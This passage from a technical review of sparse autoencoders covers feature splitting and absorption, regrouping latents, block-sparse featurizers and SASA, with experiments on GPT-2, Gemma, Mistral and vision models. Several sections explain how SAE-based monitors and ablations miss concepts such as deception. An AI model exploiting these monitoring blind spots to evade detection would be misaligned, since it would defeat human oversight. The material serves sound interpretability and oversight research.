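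Their synthetic experiment suggests that tight budgets do matter for large features. Each artificial activation combined four of 256 features, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions each. The SAE used *TopK* training, which keeps the $k$ most active latents and sets the rest to zero. With a budget of 64 active latents, a 16-dimensional feature took up 32 latents on average. When the researchers halved the budget, it took up 647, and the share of its variance that the SAE explained fell from 93% to 47%. Four-dimensional features took up about two latents per dimension, or 8 in total, under both budgets, as expected if each axis needs one latent for each sign.

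### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

A better explanation for the circle is the L1 penalty in the standard training loss, which grows with the total activation of the latents. Suppose the dictionary already contains two perpendicular directions that span the plane. Representing the point halfway between them, $(0.71, 0.71)$, takes a total activation of 1.41. A third latent pointing straight at that point would need an activation of only 1.

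The diagonal direction still gives a lower loss when reconstruction error is included. Dalili and Mahdavi use a loss that adds the penalty to half the squared error. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for the two original directions is lowest when each is activated at 0.61. The error term is then 0.010 and the penalty is 0.121, for a total of 0.131. With the diagonal direction alone, the best activation is 0.9, and the total is 0.095.

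They prove that something similar holds in any number of dimensions. The penalty makes it optimal to shrink every coefficient by $\lambda$, which leaves an uncorrected error of size $\lambda$ along each basis direction. A new direction with coordinates $c_1, \dots, c_d$ in that basis can pick up all these errors at once if the signs match, and its reading of them is

$$\lambda\,(|c_1| + \dots + |c_d|).$$

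Activating a latent lowers the loss once this reading exceeds $\lambda$. The reading always exceeds $\lambda$ for a unit vector, unless the vector is one of the basis directions or its opposite. Adding any other direction in the subspace therefore lowers the average loss, even though the basis could already reconstruct every value. If the dictionary has spare latents that duplicate the basis directions, even an arbitrarily small rotation of one duplicate lowers the loss.

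The proof assumes values spread evenly over a sphere, a penalty that isn't too large, and the best possible activations for each input, which a real encoder only approximates. It also covers only the L1 penalty. TopK training doesn't penalize the size of activations, so the halfway point gains no advantage there from its smaller total. It does free one slot, which the SAE could use for another feature. This might produce a similar pressure, but Dalili and Mahdavi don't claim to have shown that TopK training must fragment a feature. In practice, it seems to do so. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE, including TopK, on Llama 3.1 8B and found features spread over far more latents than they have dimensions.

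### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with "S". Suppose a model represents these as two perpendicular features, $f_1$ for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short". The obvious dictionary has one latent for each, and both are active on "short". Chanin and colleagues show that a different dictionary is cheaper. Let $\delta$ be a number between 0 and 1, and set

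| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General ("starts with S") | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific ("short") | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On other words that start with "S", the general latent is active at strength 1, as it should be. On "short", it drops to $1-\delta$, and the specific latent supplies the missing part of $f_1$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so the error term in the loss can't tell the versions apart. The sparsity term can. If "short" occurs with probability $p$ and other words starting with "S" with probability $q$, the average penalty is proportional to

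$$p(2-\delta) + q,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the general latent is completely silent on "short". With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.20$, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

This derivation allows the specific latent's decoder direction to grow longer than 1, which most training setups forbid. The conclusion still holds with unit-length directions. The specific latent must then be active at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, and the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1.

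Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature developed the predicted gap, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

Sometimes the general feature's latent still fires, but weakly. When the researchers let the strength of the general feature vary a little, its latent typically fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs that also had the specific feature. When the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, reports that such partial absorption is also common in real SAEs. A monitor with a fixed threshold could miss these cases even though the latent is active.

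A proof about the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee that training gets there. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) built artificial data from 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to half of the features occurring only alongside a particular partner. No SAE merged such a pair into one direction in 200 training runs, or in another 3,300 with a more common optimiser. But none recovered the full set of features, even when the data had no such pairs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best match for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and in the 200 main runs the latents were 10 to 28 times as densely active as the true features. The result is more a warning against using a loss function to predict what an SAE will learn than evidence that absorption is rare, because these SAEs failed before absorption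 could become the main problem.

### How often latents miss

The evidence from language models is more direct. Chanin and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, represents the first letters of words, chosen because they are easy to check. One latent in an SAE for layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although a linear probe on the same activation classified the word correctly and the model could spell it.

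A latent for the word "short" had taken over the general latent's role. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the probe's (cosine similarity 0.12), but it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent usually does. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When the researchers removed the probe direction from this latent before ablating it, the ablation had almost no effect, so the small overlap carried the spelling information.

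Every SAE tested, several hundred in all, showed absorption, and none had latents that matched the probe at detecting first letters. Sparser SAEs tended to have latents with few false alarms and many misses, and denser ones the reverse. The count of absorption cases is conservative, because it includes only those in which the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

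Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the measurement on layer 7 of GPT-2 small and extended it to ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries and animals, in ordinary text. The table gives the share of correctly probed cases in which all the main latents were inactive and another latent supplied at least 40% of the probe's reading. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch.

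| SAE | Active latents | First letters | Word families |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 60 | 22.0% | 27.1% |
| TopK | 120 | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| TopK | 240 | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| BatchTopK | 120 | 21.4% | 29.6% |
| BatchTopK | 240 | 28.1% | 27.2% |

The main latents therefore failed to activate in roughly one in seven to one in three cases. The figures for word families vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points in one setting. They probably mix absorption with splitting, since either can produce a latent that responds only to Tuesday. Allowing more active latents doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in denser SAEs, but first-letter absorption in the BatchTopK SAEs nearly doubled as the number of active latents allowed rose.

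None of these measurements involves a safety-relevant concept. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where such gaps would matter. The conditions for absorption seem likely to hold there, because deception has specific kinds, each of which implies deception in general. How often a "deception" latent misses deceptive behaviour for this reason is unknown.

### What this does to monitoring and ablation

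If an SAE divides a circle evenly among 32 latents and only one is active at a time, a monitor on one latent detects a thirty-second of the feature's values, and switching that latent off doesn't affect the rest. With absorption, the general latent covers most of the concept but has gaps that are hard to predict. In the example with probabilities 0.05 and 0.20, it misses a fifth of all cases, and every miss involves the same word. Someone who inspects only the texts on which the latent is most active wouldn't notice these misses.

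A latent's direction can be useful to an overseer even where the latent itself fails to fire. Switching off the "starts with S" latent has no effect on "short", where the latent is already zero. But in the toy model, the latent's decoder direction is still exactly $f_1$, and only the encoder has a gap. Projecting that direction out of the activation, as in the ablation formula, therefore removes the spelling feature from "short" as well, and reading along the direction detects it. This would work less cleanly in Gemma, where the main latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 with the probe. It fails with splitting, because removing one direction from the plane of a circle leaves half of the variance, however well the direction is chosen.

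Barez and colleagues list tests that would expose both faults. One tests necessity by ablating a latent and checking whether the concept disappears from the model's responses. If the concept has split, it will remain, because other latents still carry it. Another tests sufficiency by activating the latent alone and checking whether the model produces the behaviour. They also suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when the overseer already knows which concept to look for. This seems right for most monitoring, and it fits the results on first letters.

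*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends never triggering an automated action based on whether a latent fires, and using latents only to select cases for closer review, alongside filters on the model's output. In one realistic configuration, acting on 77% of the latents that matched a feature by correlation could mean acting on noise. The paper also found five cases in which a latent worked well for reading a feature but not at all for writing it, or the reverse, so a latent that works as a monitor needs a separate test before anyone steers with it.

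### Regrouping latents after training

If a dictionary contains all the pieces of a feature, it may be possible to reassemble them. Bhalla and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a few latents span the manifold's subspace, and all are active on every value. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own small region, and few are active together. *Dilution* is a mixture of the two, in which many latents overlap and no small set covers the whole manifold.

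They prove that capture is possible in principle. It requires an idealised encoder and a dictionary that contains a basis for a $k$-dimensional subspace. The cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions must also be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a plane. The diagonal direction that an L1 penalty favours has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both axes, so adding it to the dictionary breaks this condition.

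SAEs trained on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes showed capture only in a narrow range of sparsity settings, while those trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the final digit, each firing on one year in ten, and others for the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows one latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

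To find out which latents belong together, the researchers look at which ones fire together or avoid each other. They record each latent $i$ as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $b_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents are related after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, as latents for Monday and Thursday would. A standard algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Finally, the researchers check that each group's activity occupies only a few dimensions.

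Engels and colleagues had instead clustered latents by the similarity of their directions, which was enough to find the calendar circles. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because latents that span a plane may be perpendicular and latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. They compared several measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the three concepts most clearly, and similarity of direction did less well. This test was very small, but the full method also recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and it found a manifold for the degree of measurement error in scientific text, which nobody had described before.

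Regrouping adds a stage after SAE training, and the number of possible pairwise couplings grows with the square of the dictionary size. The SAE in this experiment had 32,768 latents, or about 537 million pairs. The researchers call the method unreliable and "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several unrelated things make it harder to see which latents fire together. The groups are also least distinct under dilution, which is the regime the researchers found in practice. Goodfire is working on architectures that would look for manifolds directly.

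Still, groups seem to be more consistent across SAEs than individual latents are. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same model, the individual latents matched poorly, but the coordinates that the latents jointly gave to a particular manifold matched well. An overseer who switches to a new SAE would probably have to find and validate every latent again, while the subspace of a well-recovered group should change less.

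The subspace also seems to be the most useful part of the group. For days and colours, projecting the original activations onto the span of the group's directions recovered the shape more faithfully than the latents' activations or the partial reconstruction from them. As with "short", the directions kept information that was lost when the encoder switched latents on or off. These comparisons measure how well a group recovers a shape, not how well it detects or removes a concept.

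Regrouping also suits splitting better than absorption. Adding the "short" latent to the "starts with S" group would close the gap in detection. But the two latents span a plane that contains the meaning of "short" as well as its spelling, so ablating that plane would remove both.

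## Learning groups directly with group sparsity

Regrouping latents after training depends on the pieces the SAE happened to learn. Group sparsity builds the groups into training, so that the directions in a group switch on and off together. The *group lasso*, which the statisticians Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced in 2006, applies the same idea to regressions in which some variables only make sense together, such as the yes/no variables that encode one multiple-choice answer. It includes or excludes each set of variables as a whole.

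### The group lasso

The L1 penalty of a standard SAE adds up the activations of individual latents. The group lasso computes the L2 norm (the length) of each group's activations and adds up those norms:

$$\lambda \left( \lVert z_1 \rVert_2 + \lVert z_2 \rVert_2 + \dots + \lVert z_G \rVert_2 \right).$$

Here $z_g$ is the list of coordinates of group $g$, and $G$ is the number of groups. If every group has one member, the penalty reduces to the L1 penalty. Two latents active at strength 1 add 2 to the penalty when they belong to different groups, but only about 1.41 when they share one. Training can therefore lower the penalty by putting directions that are often active together into the same group.

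The shrinkage step shows what this does to a single group. Let $p_g$ be the group's coordinates before the penalty acts, and let $\theta$ be a threshold. The coordinates that minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_g - p_g \rVert_2^2 + \theta \lVert z_g \rVert_2$ are

$$z_g = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert p_g \rVert_2},\; 0\right) p_g.$$

The step subtracts $\theta$ from the group's norm without changing its direction. If the norm is below $\theta$, the step sets the whole group to zero. The L1 penalty instead subtracts $\theta$ from the size of each coordinate separately. With $\theta = 1$, the two compare as follows.

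| Before | Group shrinkage | Coordinate-wise shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, 3) |
| (3, 0.5) | (2.01, 0.34) | (2, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The group (3, 4) has a norm of 5, so the group step multiplies it by 0.8 and keeps its direction. Coordinate-wise shrinkage rotates it by about three degrees. It also moves (3, 0.5) onto the first axis, which would erase the information if the angle encoded a day of the week. The group (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5, and the group step sets both its coordinates to zero.

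Unlike L1, the group penalty does not reward an SAE for adding directions to a plane it can already reconstruct. The penalty is 1 for every point on the unit circle, so adding a third latent halfway between two perpendicular ones would not reduce it.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply the idea to neural networks under the name *block-sparse featurizers* (BSFs), "block" being their word for a group. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few points plus noise, and that each point comes from its own low-dimensional subspace. A group is on with probability $\pi$, and its value is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. Given an activation $h$, the most probable set of coordinates is the one that minimises

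$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active groups}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and vol is the volume of the ball. The cost of switching on a group therefore rises with its dimension. If $\pi$ is 1% and $R$ is 10, a one-dimensional group costs $7.6\sigma^2$, a plane $10.3\sigma^2$ and a three-dimensional group $12.9\sigma^2$. Three separate one-dimensional groups would cost $22.8\sigma^2$, so a shared group is cheaper for coordinates that always occur together, and separate ones are cheaper for coordinates that rarely do.

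Finding the exact minimum is computationally infeasible in general, so the paper tests three approximations. In each, a linear encoder computes the coordinates $p_g$, a rule selects which groups stay active, and a linear decoder adds up their contributions.

| Variant | Rule | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Keep the $k$ groups with the largest norms | Learned separately |
| Grassmannian | Keep the $k$ groups with the largest norms | Encoder is the decoder transposed and rescaled; directions within a group are perpendicular |
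| Group lasso | Shrink each group by its own learned threshold | Learned separately, with the group lasso penalty in the loss |

None of the variants uses a ReLU. A ReLU would force both coordinates of a plane to be non-negative, leaving only a cone, which is a quarter of the plane if the directions are perpendicular. Representing a circle would then again require several groups.

An active group's norm gives the strength of its concept, and its coordinates give the concept's value. But the axes are arbitrary, since rotating them inside the subspace changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to each group's contributions before interpreting them.

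### Recovering known shapes

To test whether training finds the right groups, Fel and colleagues generated artificial activations from 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were line segments, and the rest were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and disks. Each activation was the sum of four features, without noise. They matched each feature to the group whose firing best predicted that the feature was present, then computed $R^2$, the share of the variance in the feature's contribution that this group alone reconstructs.

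The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and an oracle that knew which subspaces were active scored 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though the researchers let it use as many latents per feature as the feature had dimensions.

These activations have exactly the structure that BSFs assume, so the experiment doesn't show whether real activations have it too. It also puts some competing methods at a disadvantage. *Mixture of factor analysers* models activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and local directions of variation, and assigns each activation to one region. It scored 0.38 because four features added together don't fit into one region. A poor score on these artificial sums evidently doesn't rule out a useful method for language models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) trained this method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and reports that it often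 steers those models better than SAEs do.

BSFs were less reliable in a second test. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained the Grassmannian variant on a similar collection of shapes, with 256 three-dimensional groups, of which four could be active. They also helped the SAE by regrouping its latents after training, using statistics of how the latents fire.

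| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best regrouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovers much of what the SAE lost, but it works less well when separate features often fire together, because they look like one. The BSF doesn't have this problem, but its mean of 0.77 is still well below the figures in *Structuring Sparsity*, perhaps because Fel and colleagues searched for each method's best settings.

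Much of the shortfall came from features that had split across groups, almost always two. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random starting point. Every feature ended up in a single group in at least one run, so no shape was impossible to capture, but disks and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral) split in others. Changing the number of groups made no difference, even with exactly as many groups as features. Allowing more active groups made splitting worse, and with eight instead of four, every feature split.

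The researchers followed 83 such pairs through training. Both groups began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time, and for a while their subspaces grew more alike. Then the subspaces moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, with each group covering variation the other missed. By that point, dropping either group would raise the loss. The researchers don't fully understand why the pairs form.

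Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, selects groups in order of norm, largest first, and skips any group whose subspace overlaps noticeably with that of a group already selected. Two groups that share a feature can then no longer each represent part of it on the same input, so each has to learn the whole feature. Their overlap rises, and once it passes a second threshold, the group that has been selected over the other more often keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

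### Groups in vision models

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This total covers which groups are active, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary itself. Identifying the active groups takes the most bits, about 148 for 16 of 4,096 groups. With three directions per group, an SAE that could switch all 12,288 directions separately would need about 449 bits to identify 48 active latents.

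On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, groups gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The best group size for the Grassmannian variant was two to four dimensions, and it shrank as the dictionary grew. For the vanilla variant it was one to three, so the advantage over single directions was less clear. The minima in description length were shallow, and the researchers trust the general trend more than any particular size.

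They also measured how many dimensions the groups use. When they allowed each group 16 dimensions, the average *stable rank*, a count that gives little weight to dimensions with little variance, stayed near three. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, and point out that images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

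That conclusion seems too strong, because a group that uses three dimensions may hold three separate features. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw this on artificial data, where one group sometimes captured up to three unrelated line segments. Stable rank can't distinguish that case from a single three-dimensional feature. The separability and mixture indices that Engels and colleagues used on the calendar circles would be a better test.

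Some individual groups are more convincing. In InceptionV1, an older image model, different neurons and SAE latents respond to curves at different angles. One BSF group responded to curves at all of these angles. Its largest component (59% of the variance) completed one cycle as the curve rotated through a full circle, and its second (18%) completed two, like the twice-a-year component of the months. In DINOv3, one group tracked the amount of sunlight on twelve rendered objects, regardless of the object.

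A single BSF group also detected ImageNet classes, such as a breed of dog, with a higher F1 score than a single SAE latent did. However, the researchers used the class labels to fit the best direction inside each group, while the SAE latent had only its own direction. The result shows that the group contains a good direction for the class, but not that the detector needs more than one direction.

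To study steering, Fel and colleagues trained a BSF on the image generator SDXL and picked out groups for concepts such as pretzels, hats and cups of coffee. They then set a group's coordinates to different points within the region that real activations occupy. In their examples, this changed the twist of a pretzel, the brim of a hat and the milk pattern in a cup of coffee. A single direction could only turn "pretzel" up or down. But they show only example images, and they don't measure how often steering worked or compare it with single-direction steering.

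Fel and colleagues suspect that their method would suit language less well than images, because the structure of language may be hierarchical or change over time. An informal model card, *bsf_070926*, provides weak evidence for this. It describes a BSF trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, in which only 362 of the 4,096 groups were in use and about eight that were always on carried half of the energy.

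### Learning groups in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi designed their method, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), for language models. Its selection rule is the same as in the vanilla BSF. An encoder $E_g$ gives each group's coordinates, the groups with the largest norms stay on, and a decoder $D_g$ maps their coordinates back to activation space. The main addition is a penalty on the dimension of each group:

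$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*.$$

The first term is averaged over activations. The matrix $D_g E_g$ describes what group $g$ can do to an activation, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. A matrix that passes two directions unchanged and blocks all others has two singular values of 1 and the rest 0, so its nuclear norm is 2. The nuclear norm pushes small singular values towards zero, as the L1 penalty does with latents. A six-dimensional group that represents a plane should therefore end up using only two dimensions.

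Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this loss favours whole groups in a simple case. Suppose there is one feature, its values are spread evenly over a sphere, and only one group may be active. If the penalty isn't too large, every solution with the lowest loss assigns almost all values to the same group, and that group spans the feature's subspace. Roughly, this is because the values in even a small part of a sphere vary in every direction, so a second group would need just as many dimensions as the first, increasing the penalty. The proof doesn't cover activations that contain several features at once, the case that matters in practice.

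On artificial activations with several features, SASA's groups still worked well for large features. With 64 active numbers per input, a 16-dimensional feature took 1.2 groups of width 16 on average, and with 32 active numbers it took 2.1 groups of width 8. The TopK SAE used 32 and 647 latents, respectively. The improvement on large features came with worse reconstruction of smaller ones. With 32 active numbers, SASA explained 92% of the variance of one-dimensional features, compared with nearly 100% for the SAE.

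The nuclear-norm penalty only partly adapted the groups to the dimension of their features. In a separate experiment with groups of width 10, it reduced the effective rank of groups that held a one-dimensional feature from 7.1 to 4.2, and left groups with eight-dimensional features almost unchanged. An overseer who ablated a group to remove a one-dimensional feature would therefore still remove about four dimensions.

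### The comparison on GPT-2

In the main language-model comparison, every method was trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with 24,576 directions, 300 million training tokens and 120 active numbers per token. SASA divided its directions into 4,096 groups of 6, with 20 groups active per token. The baselines were TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the last of which learn several nested dictionaries.

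| Measure | Best SAE baseline | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption, word families | 46.4% (Matryoshka) | 23.9% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 21.7% (TopK) | 11.3% |
| Predicting the family member | 68.9% (BatchTopK) | 86.2% |
| Preserving the model's predictions | 99.7% (BatchTopK) | 98.7% |
| Explanation score | 88.4% (Matryoshka) | 83.2% |

Mean absorption is the share of a concept's representation that comes from latents or groups other than the main ones, so lower is better. Member prediction tests whether the units that best detect a family, such as weekdays, can also be used to predict which weekday it is. SASA could use one group of six coordinates, and the SAEs could use up to six latents.

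SASA was better on these measures but reconstructed activations less accurately. The fourth row measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, where 100% means no loss and 0% means predictions are as poor as when zeros replace the activations. SASA lost 1.3 points, about four times as much as BatchTopK, which lost 0.3. SASA's groups were also harder to describe. For the explanation score, a language model writes a description of each latent or group, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate that latent or group.

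The family result partly reflects the choice of unit. Dalili and Mahdavi scored each SASA group as one unit and each SAE latent as one unit, and a group's six directions are likely to leave fewer gaps than a latent's single direction. Allowing up to 24 coordinates per family raised member prediction to 94.8% for SASA and 86.7% for BatchTopK, which halved the difference between them. The SAE had evidently kept much of the information but spread it over more latents.

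The first-letter test is stricter because it scores single coordinates for every method. SASA's lead on this test depended on the settings. BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA with 60 active numbers (9.1% compared with 10.7%), and so did TopK with 120 active numbers in a dictionary twice the size (13.2% compared with 16.6%). SASA's lead on word families was steadier but almost disappeared in the largest dictionary with 240 active numbers.

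Groups also reduced splitting but did not eliminate it. In Mistral 7B, eight SASA groups responded specifically to month names, compared with 77 SAE latents. Two of these groups accounted for 67% of the groups' total activity on months. In the dominant group, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

Other groups covered more than one concept. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, and another to sports, championships and awards. These concepts occupied different regions of the group's subspace, but they look more like separate features on the same theme than one irreducible feature. A monitor could detect the theme from such a group's norm alone, but it would need the coordinates within the subspace to detect a particular concept.

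### Removing and adding months and weekdays

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the groups affect what Mistral 7B writes. They gave it prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and measured the total probability of all weekday names as the next word. For months and for weekdays, they chose the group whose norm best separated the names from other tokens. They removed the activation's component in that group's eight-dimensional subspace at layer 8, at the position of the first month or weekday name.

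| Subspace removed | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Group for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random, eight-dimensional | 86.1% | 90.0% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed component also had almost no effect. These controls show that the result depends on this particular subspace rather than on the number of dimensions or the size of the change.

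Removal was incomplete, though. When the researchers replaced the first name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp", the names had a probability of only about 5%, so ablating the group closed little more than half of the gap. The remaining gap may come from other groups, or from information about the name that reached later tokens before layer 8.

To add a concept, they averaged the selected group's contributions at month or weekday names in four sentence templates, then added that vector at the position of the unrelated noun in twelve other templates. At twice its natural length, the month vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, and the weekday vector raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. With vectors of the same length, the probability reached at most 11.3% for the control groups and 5.9% for random vectors. In sentences written for weekdays,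 the month vector made month names more likely than weekday names (56.8% compared with 8.7%).

This is steering along a single direction, since the researchers added the same vector every time. The group helped to find a good direction, but the experiment made no other use of the subspace. Neither test included a direction from the difference in means or from an SAE latent, which would be the most informative control for an overseer. The experiments show that SASA finds subspaces that affect the model's behavior, but not whether a single direction would have done as well.

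### Which earlier problems remain

Engels tried group sparsity with two co-workers in 2024, soon after finding the calendar circles, and published mostly negative results in 2025. They trained SAEs with the group lasso penalty and groups of two, first on 1,600 artificial circles in a 200-dimensional space and then on GPT-2.

At first, both latents in a group learned the same direction, because this lowers the penalty. One latent at strength 1 has a penalty of 1, but two identical latents, each at strength 0.5, produce the same vector with a penalty of only 0.71. An extra penalty on similar directions within a group solved the problem. The Grassmannian BSF can't learn such duplicates because its directions have to be perpendicular.

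Several groups also learned the same plane, and the three never solved this. The problem persists in a milder form in ten BSF runs on artificial shapes and in SASA's eight groups for months. Dalili and Mahdavi report that the subspaces of different SASA groups rarely overlap much, with only 0.16% of pairs containing directions whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. This rules out near-copies but not splitting, because the pairs that Jerpelea and Ananthram studied ended up almost perpendicular.

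Engels and his co-workers also had to fix the group sizes before training, although most features might need one dimension and others more than two. Once training had placed a direction in the wrong group, nothing in the loss moved it to the right one. When they shuffled the directions of a trained dictionary between groups, further training couldn't restore the original arrangement.

Jerpelea and Ananthram had the same problem when they mixed groups of one, two and three dimensions. The larger groups tended to have larger norms, so they were selected even for the line segments. Dividing each norm by the square root of the group's size favoured the one-dimensional groups instead. Two other selection rules also failed. The right assignment would have had a lower loss, but moving a feature to another group first raises the loss for a long stretch of training.

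Choosing a group size therefore remains a compromise. SASA fixes the total number of active coordinates, so wider groups mean fewer active groups. The table shows results for a GPT-2 dictionary of 12,288 directions with 120 active coordinates.

| Group width | Mean absorption, word families | Mean absorption, first letters | Preserving predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% | 12.3% | 99.0% |
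| 4 | 36.0% | 14.7% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 25.5% | 15.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 13.2% | 98.4% |

Wider groups helped a lot with families, which have several members to distinguish, and hardly at all with first letters. Even for families, more width didn't always help. With 240 active coordinates, absorption was higher at width 8 (50.5%) than at width 6 (36.6%).

The baselines have improved since the earlier attempt, which compared its groups mainly with already outdated ReLU SAEs. Engels expected Matryoshka SAEs and clustering to be hard to beat. SASA beat Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, and the Grassmannian BSF beat regrouped latents on artificial data. However, the GPT-2 absorption scores compare SASA with individual latents. Regrouped latents would be a harder baseline, and the obvious one for anyone who already has a trained SAE.

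Engels also doubted that anyone could tell a multidimensional feature from several correlated one-dimensional ones, and the 2026 methods haven't changed this. The difference affects how much damage ablation does, because ablating a group that contains several features removes them all. Jerpelea and Ananthram found the opposite problem in real vision models, where they had to ablate quite a few groups at once before a feature's effect disappeared. An overseer therefore can't assume that learned groups and concepts match one to one.

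None of these experiments involved deception, harmful requests or any other safety-relevant concept. Groups should help most when there are many values to distinguish, as with months, pretzels and curve angles. A concept that is simply present or absent is closer to "starts with S", and on first letters groups had a smaller advantage that depended on the settings.

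## Hierarchical penalties and nested dictionaries

Groups reduce absorption by merging directions into subspaces. A less drastic remedy keeps one direction per latent but orders the latents from general to specific, so that the specific ones add detail to the general ones instead of replacing them.

### A penalty built on a tree

The idea is older than SAEs. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) arranges a dictionary's directions in a tree and allows a direction to be active only if all its ancestors are, so switching off a node also switches off everything below it. This is a form of group sparsity with overlapping groups, where each node's group contains the node and all its descendants.

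Suppose the tree has "harmful request" at the top, with "weapons" and "fraud" below it, and let their strengths be $z_h$, $z_w$ and $z_f$. The three groups are the whole tree, weapons alone and fraud alone. If all groups have equal weight, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\sqrt{z_h^2 + z_w^2 + z_f^2} + |z_w| + |z_f|\right).$$

The shrinkage step works from the bottom up. With a threshold of 1, it first subtracts 1 from the size of each child's strength, stopping at zero, and then subtracts 1 from the norm of all three strengths together. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) notes that such an exact solution exists when any two groups are either nested or disjoint, and that other overlaps make the step harder.

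| Before (harmful, weapons, fraud) | After |
|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0.5) | (1.29, 1.29, 0) |
| (3, 0.8, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (0.3, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.2, 3, 0) | (0.10, 1.00, 0) |

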